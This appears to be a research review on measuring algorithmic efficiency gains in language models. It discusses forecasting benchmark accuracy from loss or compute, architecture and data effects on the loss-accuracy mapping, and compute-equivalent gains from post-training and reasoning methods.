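Models with a loss above 2.2 score at chance on MMLU, so the benchmark can't show an efficiency gain between two recipes that both stay above that threshold, whatever its cause. The 2.2 figure applies only to the tokenizer and training text that Du and colleagues used, so another developer's models would start to beat chance at a different loss.

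### Predicting accuracy in two steps

Developers want to know how a large model will score before they pay to train it. The usual method first predicts the loss on the benchmark's correct answers from compute, or from model size and data, and then converts this task loss into accuracy with a sigmoid:

$$\text{accuracy} = b + \frac{a}{1 + e^{\,k(L_{\text{task}} - L_0)}}.$$

Here b is the chance level, a + b is the ceiling, L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between them, and k sets the steepness. Measuring efficiency from a benchmark means running this calculation backwards, from a score to the compute that would have produced it. Errors in the forecast are therefore a guide to errors in the estimated efficiency gain.

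Meta used the method for its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the team first fitted a line relating compute to the loss on ARC Challenge answers, using small models trained with up to 10²² FLOP. It then fitted a curve relating loss to accuracy, adding the older Llama 2 models because the small models covered too little of the curve. The forecast was only slightly below the final score, an impressive result for a 3,800-fold extrapolation in compute. But this is one benchmark and one model, and the paper gives no figure for the error.

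Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models to predict the accuracy of two larger ones, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Training the ladder took about 1% of the compute used for the larger models. On four of eight tasks, the predicted accuracy was within 2 points for both models. The average errors across all eight tasks were 3.8 and 4.2 points, so the errors on the other four must have averaged more than 5 points. The larger errors tended to be on tasks with noisy scores.

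Later work questioned whether the detour through loss helps. Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and predicted accuracy on twelve benchmarks directly from compute C, with the formula

$$-\ln Q' = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}, \qquad Q' = \frac{Q - Q_{\text{chance}}}{1 - Q_{\text{chance}}}.$$

Q is the accuracy, and Q′ is Q rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1. On held-out models with up to 6.7 times more compute, the direct formula's predictions were off by 1.5 points on average, compared with 4.7 for the two-step method with a sigmoid. The two-step method often fitted the smaller models better but extrapolated worse. Krajewski and colleagues think this is because the second step amplifies errors from the first. Their comparison involves a much shorter extrapolation than Meta's. When fitting the direct formula, they also left out runs that scored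 less than 5 points above chance, because those scores were too noisy.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports a similar ordering over an 18-fold extrapolation. Predictions of OLMo-3-7B's accuracy on ARC Challenge were typically off by 13 points when based on loss, 7 when based on compute, and 2 when based on the best alternative proxy. However, choosing the best of several proxies for each task gives them an advantage.

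Forecasts of accuracy can be wrong even when the future loss is known exactly. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used logistic curves to predict accuracy from the true average loss at each point of a training run. The predictions were off by an average of 3.56 points across 66 tasks. A small neural network trained to forecast accuracy was off by 1.99 points. It received the losses on 256,000 individual tokens instead of their average, which Hu and colleagues consider an important reason for the improvement.

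However, the network's inputs also included the accuracies from the first 20% of each run, and these seem to account for most of its lead. On ARC Challenge, the logistic curve had an error of 3.2 points, compared with 1.6 for a version of the network with no loss information and 1.4 for the full network. On eight of the ten main benchmarks, the network predicted less accurately with average token probabilities than with no loss information. The individual losses therefore carry information that the average discards, but a model's earlier scores predict its later accuracy better than either.

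### How often the mapping fails

The forecasts above mostly concern tasks chosen because they behave well. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues and checked how many followed a simple curve, with accuracy a linear function of the transformed loss. Only 18 (39%) did. On the rest, as loss fell, scores got worse, rose and then dropped, fluctuated too much to fit, showed no trend, or jumped.

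For measuring efficiency, 39% is probably too low. It counts tasks whose accuracy jumped as failures because a straight line can't describe them, but a sigmoid can, and Lourie and colleagues class them as hard to extrapolate rather than as lacking a pattern. Some trends were also missing because of how the experiments were set up. The yes-or-no benchmark BoolQ showed no trend in one set of models whose losses covered a narrow range, but a visible one in a set with a wider range. Commonsense QA gave a clean curve in one study and a curve that changed direction in another, which used fewer answer options, among other differences. Cases where accuracy falls as loss falls are a more serious problem, because the same score can then correspond to more than one loss.

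The choice of text for measuring loss can also reverse a comparison. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader collection that includes code. On HellaSwag, a test of how everyday scenes continue, both groups fell on the same curve of accuracy against loss when the loss was measured on C4. When it was measured on programming languages, the C4 models seemed to achieve much better accuracy at a worse loss. One would expect this, because the C4 models had read little code and HellaSwag doesn't test it. On the conversational benchmark CoQA, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which training set looked better.

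The mapping from loss to accuracy is much more consistent when the training data doesn't change. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models with 14 million to 600 million parameters fell on one steadily rising curve per task, whether the developers repeated the same documents or added paraphrases of them. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a broader 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that with the pretraining data fixed, loss corresponded to capability across changes in scale, training settings, architecture and even tokenizer.

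This probably explains part of the error that Hu and colleagues found. They fitted a single logistic curve per task to models trained on 24 datasets. On two outside model families, which differed in data, size and architecture, the curves' errors were about four times as large as on new runs of familiar models. An analyst can therefore put some trust in a fitted mapping when comparing an old architecture with a new one on the same data. Comparing models from different developers or years is riskier, because their data almost certainly differs, and models with equal loss may then have unequal accuracy.

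One alternative is to skip loss and relate compute directly to the best benchmark scores achieved with it. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for thousands of openly available, post-trained models in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the score that only 2% of models exceed at a given pretraining compute. A sigmoid in the logarithm of compute described this upper boundary well, even though base models' scores sometimes fell as compute rose. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the boundary was 83% on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and 54% on the hardest level of the mathematics benchmark MATH.

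Zhang and colleagues also checked whether a boundary fitted to one period still held in the next. It did on four benchmarks, but newer models kept exceeding the old boundary in mathematics. Taken literally, a boundary that doesn't move means that models need as much compute as before to reach a given top score, so efficiency has not improved. But most of the periods lasted only three months. If efficiency tripled every year, it would grow by a factor of 1.3 in three months. That might raise a score by only a point or two, which the test could easily miss.

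### A steady gain measured on a benchmark

Suppose accuracy on a four-option benchmark follows

$$\text{accuracy} = 25\% + 75\% \times \sigma\big(2(x - 24)\big),$$

where x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute and σ is the logistic function. A threefold efficiency gain has the same effect as adding 0.48 to x. At x = 22 it raises accuracy by 2 points, from 26% to 28%. At x = 24 it adds 17 points, from 62% to 79%, and at x = 26 less than 1, from 98.7% to 99.5%.

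Now suppose a developer trains one model a year, always with 10²² FLOP, and its methods become three times as efficient every year:

| Year | Accuracy (%) | Change in points | Logit after removing chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.3 | | −4.00 |
| 1 | 28.4 | 2.1 | −3.05 |
| 2 | 33.2 | 4.8 | −2.09 |
| 3 | 43.2 | 10.0 | −1.14 |
| 4 | 59.1 | 15.9 | −0.18 |
| 5 | 76.3 | 17.2 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 88.7 | 12.4 | 1.73 |
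| 7 | 95.2 | 6.5 | 2.68 |
| 8 | 98.1 | 2.9 | 3.63 |
| 9 | 99.2 | 1.2 | 4.59 |

Straight lines fitted to accuracy rise by 5.5 points a year over years 0 to 3, 15.4 over years 3 to 6, and 3.5 over years 6 to 9. Efficiency improved by the same factor every year, but an analyst who used these slopes to measure the pace of progress would conclude that it nearly tripled and then fell by more than three quarters. Extending the line for years 3 to 6 also gives an accuracy of 105% in year 7.

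The last column applies a logit transformation, which undoes the logistic function. The analyst first rescales accuracy to Q′, so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, and then takes ln(Q′/(1 − Q′)). The result rises by 0.95 every year, so the apparent speed-up and stall disappear. The transformed scores alone show that progress was steady, but not how fast efficiency improved. To calculate that, the analyst must also know how much the logit rises with compute when the methods stay the same. Here it rises by 2 for each tenfold increase in compute, so a yearly rise of 0.95 corresponds to an efficiency gain of 0.48 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 3.

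The repair is perfect here only because the analyst knows the curve. An analyst who took the logit of the raw accuracy without removing the chance level would infer a gain of 1.13 in the first year and almost 3 in the last, so progress would still seem to accelerate. Assuming the wrong ceiling distorts gains at high accuracy. If mislabelled questions limited every model to 95% and the analyst assumed 100%, the measured gain in the last year would be 1.25 instead of 3. Krajewski and colleagues offer a version of their formula with an adjustable ceiling for this reason, but a ceiling is hard to estimate before models get close to it.

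S-curves also differ in shape. In Krajewski and colleagues' formula, ln(−ln Q′), rather than the logit, changes linearly with the logarithm of compute. In the table, this quantity changes by 0.26 in the first year and 0.95 in the last, so the same steady progress appears to speed up more than threefold. The example favors the logit because it assumes a logistic curve. But an analyst with real scores doesn't know which curve generated them, and the candidates differ most near the floor and the ceiling. Training several models with the same recipe at different amounts of compute is the best way to find out.

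No transformation removes sampling noise. With 200 questions, the measured score in year 0 would be 25% or less roughly a third of the time, leaving the logit undefined in those cases. Even with 10,000 questions, the error in year 0 would be equivalent to a factor of about 1.5 in compute.

On this curve, a 4-point error, which is typical of two-step prediction, corresponds to a factor of about 1.3 in compute when accuracy is near 62% and about 2 when it is near 91%. Mid-range benchmark scores can therefore give a usable estimate of a threefold gain if the mapping is right, but scores close to chance or the ceiling mostly can't.

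### Getting a signal from models at the floor

Averaging more questions is an expensive way to compare weak models, and it fails if they truly score zero. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make the benchmark easier instead, by a controlled amount. They show the model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some of its words hidden, or let a stronger model influence the choice of each token. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help H, and they fit one formula to help and compute together:

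$$\text{accuracy} = \max\big(F,\; B + (A - B)\,\sigma(\beta_1 x + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\big).$$

F is the flat level at which weak models score, A and B are the upper and lower limits of the sigmoid, and the β values are fitted. Setting H to zero gives a prediction for the original benchmark. The ratio of β₂ to β₁ is the increase in compute, in orders of magnitude, that has the same effect as one unit of help.

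One test of this used Delphi, a series of base models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOP. On GSM8K, these models stay at the noise floor until about 10²² FLOP. When half the words of the solution are visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upward scores above 7%. A fit to models with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, using help from a stronger model, predicted the largest Delphi model's score of 25.9% to within 3 points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models' unaided scores predicted a score 13 points too low, and adding models up to 10²² FLOP barely improved the prediction. When fitted to only the three smallest models, the ordinary curve predicted too high a score, so near the noise floor even the direction of the error depends on which models the analyst includes.

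Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The main comparison leaves out cases in which every model in a family scored above zero. An ordinary curve would have had more usable data in those cases, so the typical benefit on easier benchmarks is likely to be smaller. Hints could also help to compare an old recipe with a new one when both score near zero, but only if they help models from both recipes equally. That would not hold if one recipe made models better at using text in the prompt without making them better at mathematics.

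Hints do not help when models reach a benchmark's ceiling, because they only make the benchmark easier. Zhang and colleagues find that on some benchmarks the best scores level off at a value that depends on model size and is stable over time, while in mathematics the limit has kept rising. Once a benchmark has saturated, analysts have to move to a harder one, and they need some models with informative scores on both to link the two scales.

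## Changes to architecture, optimizer and data that loss and benchmarks value differently

Pretraining loss predicts benchmark scores fairly well when the architecture, optimizer and training data stay the same. But algorithmic progress in pretraining consists mostly of changes to those three things. Some changes lower the loss without making the model better at a given task, and others improve task scores without lowering the loss. The efficiency gain from such a change therefore depends on the metric, even before any post-training.

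### Equal loss with unequal scores

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) produced models that had the same loss but differed in other ways. They trained on artificial text, such as sentences from a randomly generated grammar, so they could calculate the true probability of every token and the lowest possible loss. Their Transformers filled in masked words instead of predicting the next one. They usually scored a model with a linear probe, which involves freezing the model and training a linear classifier on its internal representations.

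Models with equal or nearly equal losses differed in downstream accuracy in three comparisons. When training continued after the loss had stopped falling, accuracy rose by another 1.6% on one artificial dataset and 4.0% on another. Among models of different sizes that had all almost reached the minimum loss, the larger ones were 2.0% to 6.9% more accurate. The third comparison used a model trained with an added objective meant to spoil its performance on downstream tasks. Its loss was 3.206, against 3.204 for a normally trained model, but it scored 42.3% on a grammar task where the normal model scored 49.2%.

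Liu and colleagues attribute these differences to flatness. A minimum of the loss is flat if small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. Training moves the parameters in noisy steps, and because text can't be predicted perfectly, the steps stay noisy even at the minimum. They prove that for a simple optimizer this noise pushes the parameters towards flatter minima with the same loss. Larger models can reach flatter minima because they can compute the same function as any smaller model, and other functions too. The measurements fit this explanation. On another grammar task, the sabotaged model's loss surface was more than twice as sharply curved as the normal model's, and its accuracy was 5.5 points lower.

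These results apply more to models that a developer fine-tunes than to models that answer prompts directly. All models at the minimum loss assign the same probabilities to the training text, so a test that used only those probabilities could not tell them apart. Liu and colleagues found differences by examining the models' internal representations. They also trained a linear probe on the true probabilities, as a stand-in for a perfect model. It scored 39.7% on the same grammar task, almost ten points less than a probe on an ordinary Transformer.

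Du and colleagues, who found that loss predicted scores regardless of model size, make a similar reply. They tested prompted models without fine-tuning, and they note that the theory applies at the minimum loss, which real language models are far from reaching. They also took losses and scores from the published charts for Meta's LLaMA models, and these mostly fell on one curve from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, though early in training the largest model did worse than smaller models at the same loss. Because all these models had similar architectures and used the same optimizer, AdamW, the agreement between sizes doesn't show that loss is a fair way to compare different architectures or optimizers.

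Flatness may also not be a general explanation. Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, trained models on molecules written as strings of symbols. Longer training kept lowering the loss, but on 26 of 36 tasks, linear-probe results tended to get worse as the loss fell. The curvature measure that worked for Liu and colleagues did not predict performance here either.

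### Looped and stacked models

Architecture can change the relation between loss and benchmark scores in ordinary language models too. A looped model passes its input through the same layers several times, so it does as much computation as a deeper model but has fewer parameters. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) compared a 24-layer model of about a billion parameters with a 12-layer model that used its layers twice. Both trained on 250 billion tokens with the same compute. The researchers also trained a 24-layer model with a penalty that encouraged successive blocks of layers to be similar, which made it partly resemble a looped model while keeping all its parameters.

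| | Ordinary | Looped | With similarity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 7.40 | 7.90 | 7.38 |
| Questions answered from memory | 11.2 | 9.3 | 12.5 |
| Questions about a supplied passage | 33.9 | 30.8 | 36.2 |
| Math word problems | 29.3 | 34.3 | 36.4 |
| Simple synthetic reasoning tasks | 47.5 | 51.2 | 57.2 |

The looped model was worse at predicting text and recalling facts, but better at mathematics. Comparing it with the paper's shallower ordinary models gives a rough efficiency gain for each metric. An ordinary model would need about 63% of the compute to match the looped model's perplexity, so looping's efficiency gain is 0.63, where anything below 1 is a loss. The gain is almost the same, 0.65, on questions answered from memory. On math word problems it is between 1.6 and 3.8, depending on how one extrapolates the ordinary models' scores.

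The model with the similarity penalty is a clearer case, because its perplexity was almost identical to the ordinary model's. Its column in the table shows the best of five versions. All five beat the ordinary model on math word problems, scoring from 31.0 to 36.4, but one did worse on the synthetic tasks.

Stacking, a related training method, starts with a shallow network and periodically adds layers by copying existing ones, which saves compute early in training. In *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning*, Saunshi, Miryoosefi and colleagues (2024) copied the layers in the middle of the network. At 8 billion parameters, this made training 1.26 times as fast and left the loss almost unchanged, at 1.844 instead of 1.841, but raised the score on math word problems from 34.9 to 43.1.

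The contrast is sharper between model sizes. A stacked model with 2 billion parameters scored 38.2 on math word problems, higher than the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model. Yet its loss was clearly worse (1.929), and it scored lower on questions answered from memory (15.7 versus 21.1). The math scores are noisy. At 1 billion parameters, five versions of this middle stacking scored between 27.0 and 33.3, all above the ordinary model's 23.5. An older method that copies the last layers instead of the middle ones scored no better than the ordinary model, so the benefit seems to depend on which layers the method copies.

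The looping and stacking results come from overlapping teams at Google, so independent replication would be valuable. The pattern makes sense, though, because predicting general text requires many facts, which a model stores in its parameters, while a math problem requires several steps of computation, which repeated layers can supply.

### Mixture-of-experts models

If that explanation is right, a design that adds parameters without adding computation should have the opposite effect. Mixture-of-experts models have such a design, because each token passes through only a few of the network's many "experts". Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained families of these models on 125 billion tokens. They varied the number of experts per layer from 8 to 256 while keeping the number used for each token constant.

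Adding experts steadily lowered the pretraining loss, and scores on TriviaQA (trivia questions) and HellaSwag improved with it. Scores on GSM8K's grade-school math problems improved only up to a point and then fell, while the pretraining loss kept falling. The loss on the correct GSM8K answers also rose, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the decline. At equal pretraining loss, models that used more experts per token were better at reasoning. Neither reinforcement learning nor extra inference compute removed the sparser models' disadvantage.

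A shortage of data may explain part of the decline. Each added expert left less training text per parameter, and Nakamura and colleagues found that reasoning performance peaked at around 20 tokens per parameter, while recall benefited from more parameters even at lower ratios. With more text, the decline might start later or not occur at all.

*Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) found less of a conflict. Errors on downstream tasks closely followed pretraining loss at every level of sparsity, except on some tasks where sparser models did worse than their loss would suggest. The paper suggests this is because sparser models use less compute to produce an answer. Loss therefore probably gives a reasonable estimate of the efficiency gain from mixture-of-experts on knowledge tasks, but it may overestimate the gain on mathematics.

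### Improvements that fine-tuning can undo

Most people use models after fine-tuning, and an improvement to the base model does not always survive that step.

One example is very long training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its training. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token version was 2 to 3% worse on several tests than the 2.3-trillion-token version. It was only about as good as a version trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of the training compute brought no net benefit to the fine-tuned model.

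Their explanation is that longer training makes a model more fragile. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters of small models, perplexity rose more in models trained for longer. Fine-tuning had a similar effect. At first the base model improves faster than its fragility grows, but eventually the fragility grows faster.

Springer and colleagues did not see the problem in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, and the problem began at about 2,500 in the smaller model. If the ratio is what matters, the larger models were not trained for long enough to show it. Meta's Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter, so commercial models have come fairly close to the level where the problem began.

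The OLMo versions also differed in learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Developers usually reduce it towards the end of pretraining to lower the loss. Springer and colleagues removed this difference in their small-model experiments and still found growing fragility. But the learning rate can matter by itself. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models whose learning rate never fell could do worse than others before fine-tuning but best after it.

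Results are more mixed for optimizers, the rules that use a model's errors to update its parameters. In GPT-2-style experiments in *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026), Muon, a newer alternative to AdamW, had a large lead before fine-tuning. When each model was fine-tuned with the same optimizer that had trained it, Muon kept a clear advantage after fine-tuning on general instructions. With mathematics and code data, the two optimizers were about equal in the tradeoff between learning the new task and forgetting old abilities.

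*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) traces a similar problem to pretraining. Among 60-million-parameter models pretrained on a lot of data, those pretrained with Muon forgot more during fine-tuning than those pretrained with AdamW, whichever optimizer was used for fine-tuning. These models are very small, so it would be premature to discount Muon's gains at the frontier. But measuring an efficiency gain on base models is not enough to show that it holds for finished models.

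### Data changes the curve more than architecture does

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) directly compared the effects of data and design. They plotted loss on general text against loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions for more than 6,000 checkpoints. They then changed one part of the training at a time to see whether the models moved to a different curve.

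Changing the training data moved the curve a lot. Changing the tokenizer or architecture usually moved it only slightly, and model size, context length, learning rate and learning-rate schedule had almost no effect. The architectures included Llama, a Transformer, and Mamba, which processes text quite differently. The table shows models with about 420 million parameters after 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu contains web pages selected for educational value, while C4 is a more general collection.

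| Architecture | Training data | Average loss on general text | Average loss on benchmark answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 |

The two Llama models were equally good at predicting general text, but their losses on benchmark answers differed by 0.74. Switching architecture changed that loss by at most 0.16. Most of the 0.74 came from the exam questions in MMLU, where the FineWeb-Edu model's loss was 2.24 and the C4 model's was 5.33. The C4 model was slightly better on HellaSwag and the physical-reasoning benchmark PIQA. The size of FineWeb-Edu's advantage therefore depends on how many exam questions are in the test.

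Mayilvahanan and colleagues mention stacking as an exception to their result, and their conclusion covers mainstream architectures and training methods. They also measured the loss on correct answers instead of accuracy, and did not fine-tune the models. One of their Mamba models never got above chance on ARC Challenge, although its loss on the answers followed the curve smoothly. Their result gives good reason to trust loss when comparing conventional designs trained on the same data, but less reason to trust it for a design that reuses layers or for predicting what a model will do after fine-tuning.

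More compute can't always make up for a difference in training data. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* compared 528 models trained on six datasets, including web pages and computer code. As models trained on web pages got better at predicting web pages, their predictions of code improved by less and less. Even when the fitted curves were extended to unlimited model size and data, these models remained much worse at code than models trained on it. Below a certain loss on code, the efficiency gain from switching to code data is therefore infinite, because no amount of compute would reach that loss with web data.

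### Measuring a gain from better data

The two Llama models in the table also show why loss on a fixed text is a poor way to judge a filter. On FineWeb-Edu text, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu had a loss of 2.90 and the C4 model had 3.29. On SlimPajama, a broader mixture, the C4 model had the lower loss, 3.57 against 3.72. By a rough estimate from the Chinchilla formula, whose constants come from different text, the first gap would equal a factor of about 6 in compute in favor of FineWeb-Edu, and the second a factor of about 1.6 in favor of C4.

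Without counting better data, Gundlach and colleagues could account for most of the historical efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, on a logarithmic scale. This appears to leave less than a factor of ten for data, tokenizers and everything else. However, both studies measured loss, so if better data mainly helps models answer questions, both would have missed much of its value.

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), a blog post, argued that data had been the main source of progress, though it noted signs that new architectures, optimizers and reinforcement learning were starting to contribute more. Epoch AI also thinks most progress in AI software may have come from data quality, in which case "algorithmic progress" may be the wrong name for it. Better data still counts as an efficiency gain, although the usual calculation leaves out the compute used to filter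 the data.

### Recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025

In September 2026, Patel and Han published an experiment that separates the two sources. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published model recipe (the architecture, optimizer and training settings, but not the data) and one public dataset. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The datasets range from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, to Ultra-FineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from a much larger web crawl.

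They trained every combination of recipe and dataset with 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. To see how scores grew with compute, they also trained models at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, repeating each run with at least three random starting points. At each budget, they chose the model size with the lowest loss on held-out text from the model's own dataset. But they compared models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

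At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data improved efficiency 12.0-fold, and six years of better recipes improved it 3.7-fold. Data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale, which is better for dividing up the credit because efficiency gains multiply.

If the two gains were fully independent, they would multiply to 44, or about 1.9 a year. Patel and Han also compared the 2019 recipe and dataset directly with the 2025 recipe and dataset, and this gave a lower figure:

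| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Model recipe only | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Product of the two | 44 | 1.88 |
| Both together, as measured | about 15 | 1.57 |

The measured figure is the better estimate of overall progress at this scale because it doesn't assume independence. It implies that once the data was modern, the modern recipe reduced the compute needed by only a further factor of about 1.25. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent, since adding a fixed number of points for each recipe and each dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores. But compute savings don't necessarily multiply when gains in score are additive. One possible reason the further saving was small is that newer recipes help less at low compute, since a model trained on 2025 data reaches the old score with less than 10¹⁸ FLOP.

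At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the GPT-NeoX recipe had a better loss on FineWeb-Edu than the older GPT-2 recipe but scored lower on the benchmarks. Patel and Han think noise in the benchmark scores may be responsible. The Pile, a dataset that includes scientific papers, code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because most of that material is little help with the test's everyday multiple-choice questions in English. Different data would do better on a coding test. Some filters also select pages predicted to improve a model's performance, which can favor text that resembles the benchmarks.

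### Why large models may benefit differently

The largest runs in this experiment used less than a millionth of the compute of Meta's largest Llama 3 model. Patel and Han give several reasons why data might matter less for models as large as that one. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from training only on carefully chosen text, while a large one can learn what is useful even from a lot of mediocre text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so developers have to repeat it many times, which Patel and Han note tends to work worse than using a larger dataset of lower average quality. This shortage is worse for frontier models because developers train them on up to 100 times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends, to make them cheaper to run.

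Better recipes, on the other hand, may matter more than the experiment shows. Patel and Han think their main benefit was often making very large training runs possible by preventing instability or memory shortages. Small runs would not have failed without them, so the experiment captures little or none of their benefit. It also leaves out improvements to inference and to tokenizers, since all the models shared the same one. Some changes may help mainly with long contexts or with much more compute. Patel and Han cite these omissions as reasons their combined rate of 1.57 a year is well below the usual estimate of about 3.

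The gain from data should also be larger at scale, because OpenWebText contains only about 9 billion tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, so the 2019 dataset was just large enough for this experiment. A frontier run would have to repeat it thousands of times, and might then fail to match the results of a modern dataset however much compute it used. For this reason, Patel and Han expect the Pile to overtake OpenWebText at larger scales.

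The 3.24 to 1 ratio is therefore good evidence about small models on easy benchmarks, but it could be higher or lower at the frontier. The experiment also does not test synthetic data or text written by experts. Most of its datasets are different selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and developers can gain only so much by selecting from the same archive more carefully.

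## Post-training and reasoning methods that raise scores without lowering loss

Developers measure pretraining loss on the base model, so nothing they do to the model afterwards can change it. Later steps can still raise scores a great deal, which is why o1 and o3 score much higher than GPT-4o despite having nearly the same loss. Pachocki describes such methods as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from pretraining. Researchers use the compute-equivalent gain to compare these methods with improvements in pretraining.

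### How scores rise while the loss stays the same

A base model given an exam question may continue with another question, as exam papers often do. Instruction tuning trains it on requests paired with good responses so that it answers instead. Measuring the loss again after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning would not capture the benefit, because a model that has learned to give helpful answers often gets slightly worse at predicting ordinary web pages.

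Chain-of-thought reasoning lets a model use more computation by writing out intermediate steps before it answers. The network does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning first uses far more than answering immediately. The model can't do this when its loss is measured, because the evaluator supplies a finished text and records only the probability of each next token. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI states that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity.

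Search can raise scores without changing the model. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a programming problem on each attempt. If it makes 50 independent attempts and a set of tests reliably picks out a correct one, its chance of success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Its token probabilities stay the same, so its loss does too. Most tools work in a similar way. A calculator, for example, corrects the arithmetic without making the model any better at predicting text.

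Retrieval is a partial exception, because a model that looks up similar passages in a database while it predicts can have a lower loss than the base model. Davidson and colleagues cite a 172-million-parameter model with retrieval that predicted WikiText-103 better than an ordinary model trained with 43 times the compute. On two other test sets, retrieval made almost no difference.

### Converting a higher score into compute

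Davidson and colleagues were the first to apply the compute-equivalent gain systematically. They surveyed five kinds of techniques: tools, prompting, scaffolding (programs that organize a model's work over many steps), ways of choosing among candidate solutions, and better fine-tuning data. They ran no experiments, so they had to find suitable comparisons in published results.

The simplest comparison is between a small model with the technique and a larger one without it. Chain-of-thought prompting, for example, raised the GSM8K score of Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM by more than scaling the model to 540 billion parameters did. Both sizes had trained on the same amount of text, so the gain is the ratio of their parameter counts, or about 9. Where no such pair existed, Davidson and colleagues sometimes interpolated. In one study, training a model to check each step of a solution instead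 of only the final answer raised math accuracy by 8 points. In the same study, 200 times more pretraining compute raised it by 20 points, so the gain is 200^(8/20), or about 8.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning compute, as a share of pretraining | Inference compute per answer, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | above 26 on SuperGLUE, about 2 on some others | none | 5 to 50 |
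| Chain-of-thought prompting | about 9 on GSM8K | none | up to 10 |
| Web browser (WebGPT) | about 13 on long-form questions | 0.01% | 1 |
| Rating 100 candidate solutions | above 26 on GSM8K | 0.05% | 200 |
| Tree-search agent (LATS) | above 10 on coding | none | about 80 |
| Fine-tuning on science papers (Minerva) | about 5 on science and math exams, above 67 on harder math | 10% | 1 |

Most of the gains in the survey exceeded 5 and many exceeded 20, while fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the pretraining compute. Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate, but they think the full set gives a fair idea of the typical benefit. The techniques with the largest gains tended to need more compute for either fine-tuning or inference.

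### The gain from reasoning models

OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, after training it with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. Ho and Berg (2025), in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, estimated the gain by fitting an S-shaped curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute to OpenAI's GPT models. They found the compute at which this curve reaches o1's score and divided it by the pretraining compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the gain was equivalent to about 9 times as much pretraining compute.

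They did the same for o1-preview and o3, and for math problems from the hardest level of MATH and from OTIS Mock AIME, which imitates an American high-school contest. They also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. Overall, the gains were between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

Ho and Berg think this gain is plausibly larger than the Transformer's, at least on these benchmarks. The comparison depends heavily on scale because the Transformer's gain grows with compute.

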